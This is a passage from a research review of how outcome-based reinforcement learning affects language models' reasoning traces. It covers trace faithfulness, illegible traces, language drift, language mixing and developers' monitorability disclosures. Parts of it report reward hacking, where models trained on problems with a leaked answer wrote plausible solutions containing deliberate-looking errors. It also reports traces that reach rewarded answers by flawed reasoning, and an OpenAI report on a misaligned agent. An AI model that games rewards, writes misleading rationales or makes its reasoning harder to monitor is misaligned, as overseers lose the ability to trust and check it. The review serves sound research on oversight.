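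The pattern was worse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sufficiency and causal importance both ended low on most tasks. It was milder in Qwen2.5-7B, where sufficiency generally rose but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. On five tasks, a modified version of GRPO produced almost the same traces as the original version.

Results were better on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. The 50-point threshold therefore describes one set of puzzles and is not a general rule.

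One of the MATH traces also shows that a good score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace is longer and more detailed than the untrained one's, but it describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). It calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5, which earns the full reward. A verifier could follow this trace to 4.5, and the answer may well have depended on it, even though the trace describes the wrong shape.

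### Tasks that the model can learn without a trace

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn to solve many of these puzzles without reasoning. To check, they trained it again on the same tasks with the same settings, but placed the marker that opens the answer right after the question, so it could not write a trace first.

On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both scores below 0.15, training with a trace gave no advantage. Its accuracy was about 5 points lower on average than that of the model trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score was high, the reasoning model did 18 points better. The low-scoring traces were thus mostly idle. Nothing in the reward stops such a trace from shrinking into a formality, since removing useless steps costs no accuracy. (Some researchers call what remains vestigial reasoning.)

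*OraclePhys* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a language model for structural mechanics, includes a similar comparison. The model scored 0.707 after reinforcement learning with reasoning switched on and 0.760 after reinforcement learning with it switched off. Reasoning showed no benefit, though the difference isn't statistically significant on 150 test items, and the reasoning model had first gone through an extra round of fine-tuning that lowered its score.

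This kind of control is harder to run on newer models. Many are hybrids that can reason at length or reply directly, depending on a setting in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17% to 43% on AIME competition problems, but its replies grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. The model was returning to its reasoning mode and writing the trace in its reply. When Zhu and colleagues reset the small part of its activations that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the gain disappeared. Yu and colleagues' models had no such mode, and the control prompt forbade any explanation, but anyone who repeats the control on a hybrid model needs to check that the "no reasoning" version doesn't reason.

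### Tasks that need written steps

Some tasks require intermediate steps. For one of them, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* under what conditions outcome rewards teach a model to write those steps. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, in jumbled order, then names a starting point, such as B. The model writes one letter at a time until it writes the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if it stops at the correct end (here D) and 0 otherwise. The letters it writes on the way are its trace, and nobody grades them.

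They first show that the steps are necessary, because however many layers a transformer has, some version of the task is too long for it to answer immediately with full accuracy. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about shallow circuits. A single-layer transformer can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score if it writes the steps. But the reward doesn't favor sensible steps, since a model that mostly wanders backward along the correct chain also reaches the right end eventually and earns the same reward.

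Training still finds the direct route, provided that some of the training items are easy. Let n be the length of the chains and c the share of training items that start within some fixed number of steps from the end. After a training time on the order of

n² / (c ε²)

the model steps forward along the chain with a probability of at least 1 − ε every time, including on starting points that it never saw in training. If instead every training item starts far from the end, at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length away, then the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

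This happens because an untrained model hops between the chains. Over a long route it will almost certainly hop, and then it is equally likely to finish at either end. One better step early on hardly affects the reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. One step from the end, a correct move usually earns the reward. The model learns to move forward there, and the same skill works further back.

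The proof covers a one-layer, simplified transformer that already has a slight preference for moving forward. To test whether the conclusion holds in practice, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, in which the model has to work out which variables depend on which. Difficulty levels ran from 1 to 15, and all evaluations used level 15.

| Training items | Accuracy at level 15 |
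|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

The model trained only on levels up to 10 beat the model trained only on the test level by almost 39 points. Training only on very easy items also failed. In a variant with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct traces as following one efficient procedure, which traces the chain back from the target and then computes forward. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce orderly, readable reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the trace, because nobody cut or altered those traces.

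Two other theoretical papers also emphasize what the model can do before reinforcement learning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model and a task about odd and even counts, that the method works efficiently if long worked solutions are not exponentially rare in the earlier training data. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) set up an experiment in which reinforcement learning would lead to thinking, which depended crucially on a pretrained model that already did better when it thought first. The low monitorability scores that Xiong and colleagues found after training on hard problems are also consistent with this.

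### Remedies

A few good examples might be enough to get a model started if it rarely writes useful steps by itself. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight of the tasks where both scores had ended near zero, including matrix rotation, bit counting and small Sudoku grids. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these traces without the final answers, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The table gives the approximate final scores.

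| Expert traces before reinforcement learning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

A few dozen expert traces produced most of the improvement, and causal importance did not improve further with more than 64. The scores also kept rising during reinforcement learning, whereas they fell when no expert traces were used.

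Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Good traces helped a great deal on these tasks, even though the model trained to reason in the control experiment had ended up not using its trace. Reinforcement learning had not produced a good trace in that model, much as Ran-Milo and colleagues' theory would predict for a model that starts without the right habits. Equal accuracy with and without a trace therefore shows that a particular model isn't using its trace, but not that the task can't benefit from one.

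Yu and colleagues' other remedy needs no expert. They added one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × SR, or reward = correctness + β × CIR

They estimated CIR from ten cut points to save computing time. Weights of 1 on the extra rewards worked best. Rewarding either CIR or SR raised that score and generally the other too, while accuracy ended about the same as with correctness alone. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 confirmed the accuracy result, although those models learned more slowly at first. The cost of calling the verifier ruled out repeat runs for SR.

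A model could earn the SR reward just by copying the question into its trace. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues also computed a stricter score after removing any paraphrase of the question, and it still rose. The rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero.

A more specific trace can still be inaccurate. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of 1s and 0s alternate. After training with a reward for correctness alone, the model gave a vague plan. After training with the CIR reward, it stated a method, produced two lists of about twenty apparently arbitrary numbers (992, 210, 689 and so on), and answered 557. Such a trace could score well on causal importance, because nobody could predict 557 before reading to the end. The model trained with the SR reward counted the swaps for two possible patterns, found that both needed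 ten, and concluded from this that the answer was −1.

*CRoS* tested both rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B, and raises doubts about the CIR reward. The model trained on two puzzles and was tested on 500 items from five others. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 41.8%. Adding SR gave 43.8%, a difference of ten items that could easily be chance. Adding CIR gave 34.2%, which was worse than the untrained model's 37.0%. On new items from the training puzzles, the CIR reward lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so Yu and colleagues' finding that accuracy holds up may apply only to the tasks a model trains on.

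The researchers' explanation is that a reward based on cutting the trace also favors traces with less information and discourages exploration and self-correction. The cupcake example is consistent with this, because a model that double-checked its answer lost half its CIR score. The researchers instead keep every line of the trace but shuffle the order, and reward traces for which shuffling makes the answer less likely. This method reached 46.8% on the unfamiliar puzzles.

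### Other interventions and larger models

Cutting a trace off mid-sentence gives the model unusual input, which can change the answer even if it doesn't depend on the missing reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Compared with the filler condition, the first half of the real reasoning still pulled decisions toward the original ones, but only modestly. Yu and colleagues' formula has no filler control, so some of the higher CIR scores may be too high. The scores near zero are more reliable because the cuts changed almost nothing in those cases.

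Changing a step avoids some of this. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In the cupcake trace, they might change "15 groups" to "17 groups". A model that relies on its trace would then answer 42.5, while one that doesn't would still answer 37.5.

With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration had much less effect than the difficulty of the task. Changing numbers in multi-step arithmetic, which the model found hard, led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. This fits Korbak and colleagues' point about difficulty, although "hard" here means hard for this model.

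DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed the altered steps far less often, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, so any effect of reinforcement learning is indirect. The trace may also still affect the answer when the rate is low. The model may ignore the altered step, or it may notice the error, write "wait, the problem says 60 children", and recover. Jia and Mu's automatic judge counted many cases of each, but the proportions depended heavily on how they worded its instructions, and human annotators found fewer real corrections than the judge did.

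In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each trace at many points and made the model answer. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the final answer. They had another language model judge from the text alone whether the trace had reached an answer.

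On a corrected version of MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, both models usually gave their final answer long before the text revealed it. On the hardest questions in GPQA, the forced answers started out much less accurate and improved along with the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the forced answers and the text-reading model gained accuracy along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 the mismatch was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its answers. Using the probe to stop the models early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The study didn't compare these models before and after reinforcement learning, so it shows how much the two finished models rely on their traces but not how training changed that.

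Cutting a trace short can also reveal that a model is using a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cut traces at several points, made the model answer, and recorded the average reward at each point. Their score is the area under the curve of these rewards, and Yu and colleagues consider the method similar to CIR. Wang and colleagues tested it by training small Qwen models on mathematics problems with the correct answer hidden in the problem's ID number. The models wrote plausible solutions, sometimes with an error that looked deliberate and led to the leaked answer, but they already gave that answer when cut off early.

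With Qwen2.5-3B, the score separated leaked-answer solutions from honest ones almost perfectly, with an F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms) near 1.0. A much larger model that read the full traces plateaued near 0.7. On coding problems, the F1 was 0.6 for the score and below 0.1 for the larger model.

A model may answer early because the item was easy for it or because it had a shortcut. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by using the model's average score before training as a baseline, assuming it wasn't cheating then. Someone examining a finished model on a public benchmark usually has no such baseline, but it is suspicious if the model answers after a tenth of its trace on an item that comparable models find hard.

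### Image quality: better traces and less dependence

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Of Chains and Gains* that training can also make traces more useful while making answers less dependent on them. In their task, the model looks at a photograph, describes its flaws, and rates its quality. The reward depends only on how well the rating agrees with the average human rating. One version of the reward counts a rating as correct if it is close enough to that average, and another rewards the model for ranking pairs of images in the right order.

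They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and then interfered with the traces. In the main test, they paired each image with a trace the same model had written about a different image. The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with human ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially degraded photographs, before and after training on that set.

| Model | Own trace | Swapped trace, compared with the image shown | Swapped trace, compared with the other image |
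|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, closeness reward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, ranking reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, closeness reward | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models rated whatever the trace described and practically ignored the photograph. After training, the 7B models mostly rated the photograph, while the 32B model still relied more on the trace.

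The traces had nevertheless improved. When the untrained 7B model rated images using traces from the model trained with the closeness reward, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model scored 0.89 with its own traces and 0.88 with the untrained model's. It had become better at both describing images and judging them directly, and its ratings hardly depended on the descriptions. The 32B model's correlation fell further without its own traces, from 0.82 to 0.66.

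Replacing the trace with meaningless filler, or shuffling its words, made almost no difference to any model, trained or not. Even the untrained models rated just as well without a meaningful trace, though they followed a misleading one when it was there. Tests that mislead a model and tests that remove information can therefore give different results for the same model, and swapping in a misleading trace does not measure how much the trace contributes in normal use. Resisting a false description counts as weaker dependence on the trace, but it is an improvement in a rating task.

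Li and colleagues then tested whether the reward would also teach shortcuts. They added text to the prompt that matched the human ratings in about 90% of training images. In one version, the text labeled the image as coming from a good or a bad source. In another, it was a neutral sentence that appeared eight times for better images and once for worse ones. As a control, they trained models on the same texts assigned at random.

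With the source descriptions, the trained model's correlation with human ratings was 0.88 when the text matched the quality, compared with 0.82 for the control. Reversing the text lowered the trained model's correlation to −0.03, while the control's stayed at 0.82. Even the repeated sentence, which has nothing to do with quality, worked as a shortcut. Repeating it eight times instead of once raised the rating of the same photograph by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. A test set with the same accidental pattern as the training set would have shown only an improvement.

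## Why do some trained models write traces that people cannot read?

The most likely reason is that outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward readable wording, so the wording can become hard to read during training. This seems to have happened in R1-Zero and in some of OpenAI's models, but it is rarer than early reports suggested. The most widely cited example, gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's traces, probably came from a badly configured server. A fluent trace can also be hard to use if it skips steps that the reader needs.

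### Fourteen models and a faulty server

Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then wrote coherent answers. The Claude models' traces were more legible.

For the R1 test, Jose took 100 GPQA questions and removed the answer choices to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for harder-to-read text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable traces. Traces also became less readable as questions got harder.

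To test whether the unreadable passages helped, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the unreadable text. But the cuts also removed any readable reasoning that came later, so the experiment can't show what the unreadable text itself contributed.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist re-ran the R1 test with Jose's code. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passed the requests to a hosting company called Targon. The re-run used another host, Novita. Both companies apparently served the model at the same reduced numerical precision.

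| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. No Novita trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 drew complaints about problems such as repetitive explanations of chemical notation. The Targon traces contained what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", which looks like words picked at random from the model's vocabulary. Badly configured R1 servers had produced token soup before, in both final answers and traces.

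Gibberish traces also tended to end in wrong answers. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 did. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions.

Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims, but pointed out that unreadable text may help a model somewhat even if readable reasoning would help it more. The re-run doesn't rule this out. It shows that a properly hosted R1 does better with readable traces, but nobody tested whether the Targon gibberish was better than stopping early.

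It's hard to say how much of the original study still holds. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but isn't confident. The trend with difficulty is doubtful because harder questions usually lead to longer traces, which may give a faulty server more chances to produce errors. R1-Zero's score may be too high for the same reason as R1's, although DeepSeek-AI had independently described R1-Zero's traces as hard to read.

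The grading, done by a language model, was another weak point. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post by another researcher who had trouble reproducing the R1 result, reports that scores were not very consistent between judges and that a judge may mark a trace down for Chinese words that make sense in context. Jose had also heard that the judge gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was hard to follow but still legible.

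### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed a more explicit scale in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. To score 4 for legibility, a trace must be easy to follow and in the same language as the question. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer.

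The fragment "60 4 fif / half-two fif over, 37h" would score near 0 for legibility. It could still score well for coverage, because the judge counts steps that an expert could decode. "Molly needs cocoa for 60 children, so that's 37.5 cups" would score 4 for legibility and near 0 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues tested the judge by damaging good traces. Encoding a trace or rewriting it in a fictional language cut its legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility. They then used the judge to grade traces from five models on hard questions from GPQA, AIME and two other benchmarks.

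| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility, and the judge mostly took off points for repetitive or convoluted reasoning. Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results. Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers, because a model that fails a hard question may just be confused. This filter would have removed most of the gibberish Jose found. But these scores are more relevant to a reader who wants to know how a model solved a benchmark item, because that reader is also looking only at correct answers.

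### Can a weaker model use the trace?

A strong judge can fill in gaps that would stop a weaker reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore measured whether weak models could finish a problem from part of a stronger model's trace. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on MATH, GPQA and law school admission puzzles. They gave the opening portions of each trace, from the first few percent up to the whole, to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy over all n portions:

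transfer utility = (1/n) × Σ a(x)

where a(x) is their accuracy after seeing the first x% of the trace.

Suppose we give a weak model the cupcake problem four times, with a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of a trace. If the trace has set out the 15 groups and the cups per group by the halfway point, the weak model might succeed every time except the first, for a score of 0.75. If the trace contains only "scale up the recipe" until it ends with 37.5, the score is 0.25.

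A trace that opened with the answer would score 1 on transfer utility, so Roytburg and colleagues also measure how evenly the help is spread. They record where in each trace the weak model first succeeds, and divide the entropy of those positions by its maximum. If weak models always get the answer at the same point, evenness is 0. Transfer utility and evenness were negatively correlated (−0.51).

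| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least usable traces. GPT-OSS-120B fits this description, but Kimi-K2 and R1 are also among the four most accurate models, and their traces ranked first and third for usability. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, and it is almost the same after controlling for length. This suggests only a tendency, since the sample is small.

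Length mattered more, and longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (correlation 0.68). R1, which is notorious for gibberish, wrote some of the traces most useful to a weak reader.

GPT-OSS-120B's traces are almost perfectly legible to Gemini 2.5 Pro but among the least useful to a small model. Their sentences make sense, but they leave the reader a lot to work out. This also affects error checking. When Phi-3-Mini judged whether solutions to MATH problems were right, including ones with natural mistakes, its F1 score was 0.85 for R1's traces and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. On GPQA, transfer utility didn't predict the weak judges' success after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models don't know enough science to check those traces, however clearly they are written.

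Even a trace that is easy to follow may not show which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations to estimate how much including a step raised the model's chance of a correct answer. They then trained another model to predict this measure of importance from the text. Training improved the predictions a lot on incorrect responses, but on correct ones they remained far from the best possible.

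### Habits left over from training

One explanation for strange text is vestigial reasoning, named after vestigial organs. It consists of habits that training reinforced because they happened to accompany reward, even though they didn't help earn it. A useless phrase that is common in successful outputs early in training can become a habit, like the false equation in the cupcake example. Because the phrase doesn't lower reward, later training does little to remove it.

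The loan model may be an example. When one of the researchers later made the trained model decide without writing a trace, its accuracy fell only slightly. Apparently it didn't need a trace, although the experiments with frozen traces had shown that it could use one.

If an unreadable passage is vestigial, deleting it should do little harm. Such passages should also be most common on tasks the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and a penalty for length should gradually remove them. The unneeded Sudoku traces that Yu and colleagues found fit the first two predictions. But those traces and the loan model's were in ordinary English, so vestigial reasoning explains why useless text survives but not why some of it is unreadable.

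### Text that only the model can use

The unreadable text might instead help the model reach its answer, for example as a compressed code or as reasoning hidden inside innocent words. If so, deleting or paraphrasing it should lower accuracy, and any shorthand should save tokens. Jose's 53% drop in accuracy has been hard to interpret since the re-run, though it first looked like evidence that the text helps.

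*The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay, tests the idea of a compressed code on DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalized long traces during training. The model had to work out the order of events named after animals. Early in its traces it wrote mostly full sentences, but later it dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the animals' names.

The model's shorthand didn't save tokens, though it looks like a code that evolved to do so. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. A passage from later in a trace, after the model had set up its abbreviations, took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The essay explains the shorthand as an imitation of the hurried notes of people solving problems, which were in the model's training data. It examines only a few passages from one model, so it can't rule out a more efficient code elsewhere.

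### Drift

Outcome rewards don't depend on how a trace is worded, so the wording could drift in any direction that doesn't hurt accuracy. If so, separate training runs should develop different quirks, and training on readable examples should limit them.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to prove that outcome rewards permit this and supervised fine-tuning doesn't. They define drift as the average, over prompts, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write, P, and what the model writes, π:

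KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y) × log [P(z, y) / π(z, y)]

The sum runs over every possible trace z and answer y. It grows without limit as the model's probability of producing something that people do write approaches zero.

The expected reward depends only on how often the model answers correctly across all its traces. A model could move almost all its probability from "15 groups" to "fif" and get the same expected reward if its answers stayed as accurate, so the reward doesn't limit how far traces drift from readable text. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to any text in the examples, though the limit could be high.

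Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward, and suggest that making traces easier to monitor may therefore require giving up some performance. But their definition of drift includes the answer as well as the trace. A model could explain the cupcake problem in perfect English while becoming more and more certain of 37.5. Because some people would wrongly answer 24, the model's drift score would rise toward infinity as it stopped giving that answer. They acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They still count it as drift because, if a model reached a correct answer through reasoning that would lead people to a wrong one, its words would have changed meaning. That may be true for problems that people can't solve, but the theorem doesn't show that a model has to give up accuracy to keep its reasoning readable.

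Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models on grade-school arithmetic, some with outcome rewards and some by imitating worked solutions, with five runs of each. They cut each trace at ten points and asked three other small models, which couldn't see the question, to guess the trained model's answer. The table shows the difference in guessing success between the two training methods, summed along the trace. Negative numbers mean that outcome training produced less readable traces.

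| Model | Accuracy after outcome training | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, although it often failed to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve less than 10%. Sullivan and Koller argue that drift is a side effect of learning something new, so a model that mostly needs to bring out a skill it already has keeps its language.

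Sullivan and Koller also had separate runs of the same model read each other's traces. For both Llama and Gemma, runs trained on outcomes understood each other's traces less well than runs trained by imitation, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. They report that the models did use their traces to reach answers. A drifted trace can therefore help the model that wrote it and still be harder for others to follow.

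The comparison favors imitation because copying people's worked solutions directly teaches a readable style. The result shows that outcome training leads to less readable traces than imitation, but not that the traces became less readable than they were at the start. The novelty explanation rests on only three models, which differ in many other ways. Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose's original findings as support without mentioning the re-run.

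### Which explanation fits best?

Drift is the best-supported explanation, because it explains why two of the small models became harder to follow in different ways on each run. It also explains why R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning on readable traces, was harder to read than R1. The vestigial explanation probably accounts for some of the idle text. The evidence that models invent an efficient private language is weak.

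The strongest evidence for drift outside small experiments comes from OpenAI's models. Traces from o3, a 2025 model, contain strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Sullivan and Koller quote a similar fragment from GPT-5 that includes "Ear illusions". In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had helped study o3's traces reported that capability training alone had already shifted the meanings of words. The repeated strings mostly seemed to come from later safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned the traces directly.

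Other commenters replied that o3 is the exception. They had found that reasoning from most other model families, including Gemini, Qwen and Kimi, was much closer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3. They argued that if drift were inevitable, all of these models should show it. The original researcher answered that outsiders don't know whether the companies also trained those models' traces to look readable.

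The same doubt applies to Claude's legible traces in Jose's study. According to the commenters, Anthropic rewarded the text of the reasoning in earlier Claude models, and later ones learned from those models' traces. A readable trace from a closed model therefore can't show what outcome rewards do by themselves, and neither side has a test that isolates their effect. Drift looks possible by default, but the model's starting point and the rest of its training seem to determine whether it becomes severe.

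### Frontier models, and what their developers publish

In 2026, frontier developers reported some loss of readability, but it was much milder than the gibberish in the early reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of company disclosures).

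The audit also covers OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a substantial decrease in monitorability. This isn't direct evidence of unreadable traces, because monitorability can fall while the text stays readable, for example if the model leaves more out. An OpenAI report on a misaligned agent is more suggestive because the report prints plain-language "translations" next to the agent's original reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that the originals were too hard for readers to follow.

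All three companies publish some evidence on legibility, but their reports are hard to compare because they define and measure it differently, and only Google DeepMind reports it in the 0-to-4 form that Davies and Bearman recommend. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because they don't have the original traces.

Open models such as R1 and GPT-OSS give users the raw trace, but closed models often give them a summary or no reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of vendors' governance features, OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's interface can return a summary written by a model, and for its Fable and Mythos models it leaves the reasoning out by default. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their rankings because only summaries of their reasoning were available.

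Companies that show summaries instead of raw traces do so partly because competitors could train their own models on the raw traces, and partly because a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But readers can't tell from a fluent summary whether the original trace was readable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received raw traces from several developers under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Davies and Bearman want developers to offer such access routinely to qualified groups, including accredited researchers, along with enough detail about the model's design to check whether it still needs to write its reasoning down.

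## Why do models switch languages while reasoning, and does it affect the answer?

Models probably switch languages because a reward for correct answers doesn't constrain the language of the trace, and many models reason better in the languages that dominated their training data, especially English. Forcing a model to reason in the language of the question often lowers its accuracy, but the loss can be small if the model was trained to reason in that language. Most of the evidence comes from open models.

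A trace for the cupcake item might read "60 children is 15 groups of 4. 每组需要2½杯, so 37.5." The Chinese means "each group needs 2½ cups". A reader who knows no Chinese would need a translation to follow that step.

### What DeepSeek-AI changed after R1-Zero

R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace. DeepSeek-AI put this down to the base model's training data, which were mostly in those two languages. For R1, besides the conversational examples, the company added a language-consistency reward:

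language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

A 200-word trace with 10 Chinese words would earn a language-consistency reward of 0.95 on an English question. DeepSeek-AI added this reward to the others, so a trace in consistent English earned it even when the answer was wrong. The company also had a partly trained model write about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, and threw out those that mixed languages.

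*DeepSeek-R1* compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without the language-consistency reward. Traces became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward, a loss the company accepted to make the traces more readable. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward affected the scores of R1 itself, which is about a hundred times larger.

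### How often models mix languages, and from which stage

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave related models the same 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Chinese problems with a switch | English problems with a switch |
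|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example responses and human preferences | 8.8% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example responses and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0% |
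| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with the language reward | 27.1% | 0% |

Models mix languages least after training on human examples and preferences, and more after outcome-based reinforcement learning. This is mostly small amounts of English within Chinese reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about seven times per Chinese problem, but only 4.3% of its tokens were in the other language.

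R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek-AI reported. Li, Xin and colleagues suspect their decoding method caused this, because they always took the model's most probable next token, which is seldom a foreign word. They also acknowledge that the models in the table differ in more than one training stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

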